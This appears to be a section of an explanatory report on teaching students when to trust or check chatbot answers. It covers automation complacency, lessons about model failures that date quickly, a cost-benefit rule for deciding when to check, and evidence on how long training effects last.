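Highly reliable automation creates similar conditions. Students in Skitka's flight simulation followed most of the wrong instructions from an aid that was usually right. But she did not compare it with a less reliable aid, so the experiment can't show how much the aid's reliability contributed to this.

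In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, one regular AI user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The paper's main experiment suggests this might happen quickly. Each of the 36 participants did six programming tasks with an AI agent. Two of the agent's programs were correct, two failed a visible check and two passed it despite a hidden defect. When a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, participants caught 12 of 24. When one correct program came in between, they caught one of 11.

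The second figure comes from only six people and is suspiciously low. Participants caught about 39 per cent of hidden defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if the failure's effect had worn off, they would have caught about four of the 11. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how hard each task was, but a larger study might well find a smaller difference. The agent was also wrong in four tasks out of six, so the experiment shows how attention might fade after a success but not what happens when errors are rare.

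Jones and colleagues came closest to varying a language model's error rate. In their study, students who received feedback were much more easily misled by a model that had always been right than by one that had always been wrong. Nobody seems to have compared a chatbot that errs 5 per cent of the time with one that errs half the time, over enough answers for students to get used to each.

As chatbots improve, students who respond to general warnings by checking everything waste more effort, and staying attentive becomes harder. Students who check nothing, however, will miss the occasional serious error.

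### Lessons that go out of date

Many lessons try to keep students alert by showing them striking failures, but these examples can age quickly. The world map with "Sopth" on it stops working as a demonstration once an AI tool can spell country names. If students are shown an old failure and then find that their own chatbot gets the same question right, they may also discount the rest of the lesson.

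Some of the Estonian text's advice has become outdated since October 2024. It told students that ChatGPT relies solely on its training texts, which is no longer true when a chatbot searches the web. It also suggested adding "Solve step by step" to a question to reveal the reasoning. Dekoninck and colleagues found that a similar phrase, "think step by step", made one newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, stop reasoning too early and fail fairly easy problems, and they have removed it from all their prompts.

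The text also warned that ChatGPT sounds confident instead of admitting that it isn't sure. That warning is still useful for many models, but the strongest ones have improved. In August 2026, GPT-6 Astra gave 13 wrong final answers to research-level mathematics questions and presented all 13 as guesses. When Dekoninck and colleagues asked it to prove false statements, none of its 168 responses claimed a proof. Earlier models had regularly claimed to prove false statements when the researchers introduced the test in March. A lesson written that spring about chatbots "proving" false theorems would have been out of date for the best model by the autumn.

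Students who have learned to ignore how sure a chatbot sounds would miss a useful signal from such a model. But they can't assume that every chatbot gives this signal. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in the same tests, still sometimes claimed to have proved statements that were false. Results in research mathematics may also be a poor guide to how a chatbot handles a question about the Tudors.

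### Task, stakes and ease of checking

Teachers could instead have students ask how likely an error is on this kind of task, how much harm it would do and how easily they could check. If a check reliably finds errors, it is worth making when the error rate multiplied by the harm from an error is greater than the effort of checking. For example, if a mistake would take an hour to fix and a check takes two minutes, the student should check whenever the error rate is above one in 30. If the mistake would take only five minutes to fix, the same check is worth making only when the error rate is above 40 per cent.

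People already seem to reason somewhat like this. Pitts and colleagues describe a theory that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's output against its value, often without noticing. Several people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* checked AI output less when the stakes were low or they were in a hurry. A lesson could improve these judgements and also make checking easier by teaching students to substitute an answer back into an equation or go straight to the cited page.

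Making answers easier to check may help people reject bad ones in particular. In an experiment with 308 participants, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The Australian health materials had a similarly selective effect on which questions people meant to ask.

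This approach should stay useful for longer because the stakes of a question don't depend on the model, and ways of checking an equation change slowly. The likelihood of an error does change from model to model, and students can't easily estimate it for themselves. If a chatbot errs 5 per cent of the time, a student who tries it on five questions has a 77 per cent chance of seeing no errors. Teachers would have to update the material on errors regularly, including what chatbots do well. Puppart and Aru recommend that future lessons describe the tasks on which ChatGPT is reliable.

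The case for this approach still rests mostly on reasoning rather than direct evidence. No study seems to have taught one group about particular chatbot failures and another to consider the task, the stakes and how to check the answer, then tested both groups on a newer model.

### How long the effects last

There is almost no evidence on how long the effects of any chatbot lesson last. Puppart and Aru tested their students straight after they read the text. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* reports a test two days after its French workshop and calls for longer studies. No study of such a lesson appears to have measured students' reliance again after several weeks or months.

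The workshop provides some evidence of transfer to new tasks. Although students had practised on prompts from other subjects, they asked more follow-up questions than the untrained group on the test's science problems. But the workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources or deciding when not to use AI, so it provides little evidence about whether those skills would transfer.

The study also did not test whether students trained on one chatbot can judge another well. Most students in the test used GPT-4o mini, and some used other models because the first website failed. The researchers checked that vague prompts produced poor replies from all of these models, but this check did not measure the students' judgement.

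Using a helpful chatbot for longer may not build the skill either. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged the truth of news items with and without an AI's help over four weeks. They did much better with the AI, but their unaided accuracy just after using it fell steadily over the month. The paper suggests that short-term dependence or tiredness may explain part of the fall. This is a reason to test students some time after a course, on answers they have to judge alone, though the study did not involve a lesson about AI.
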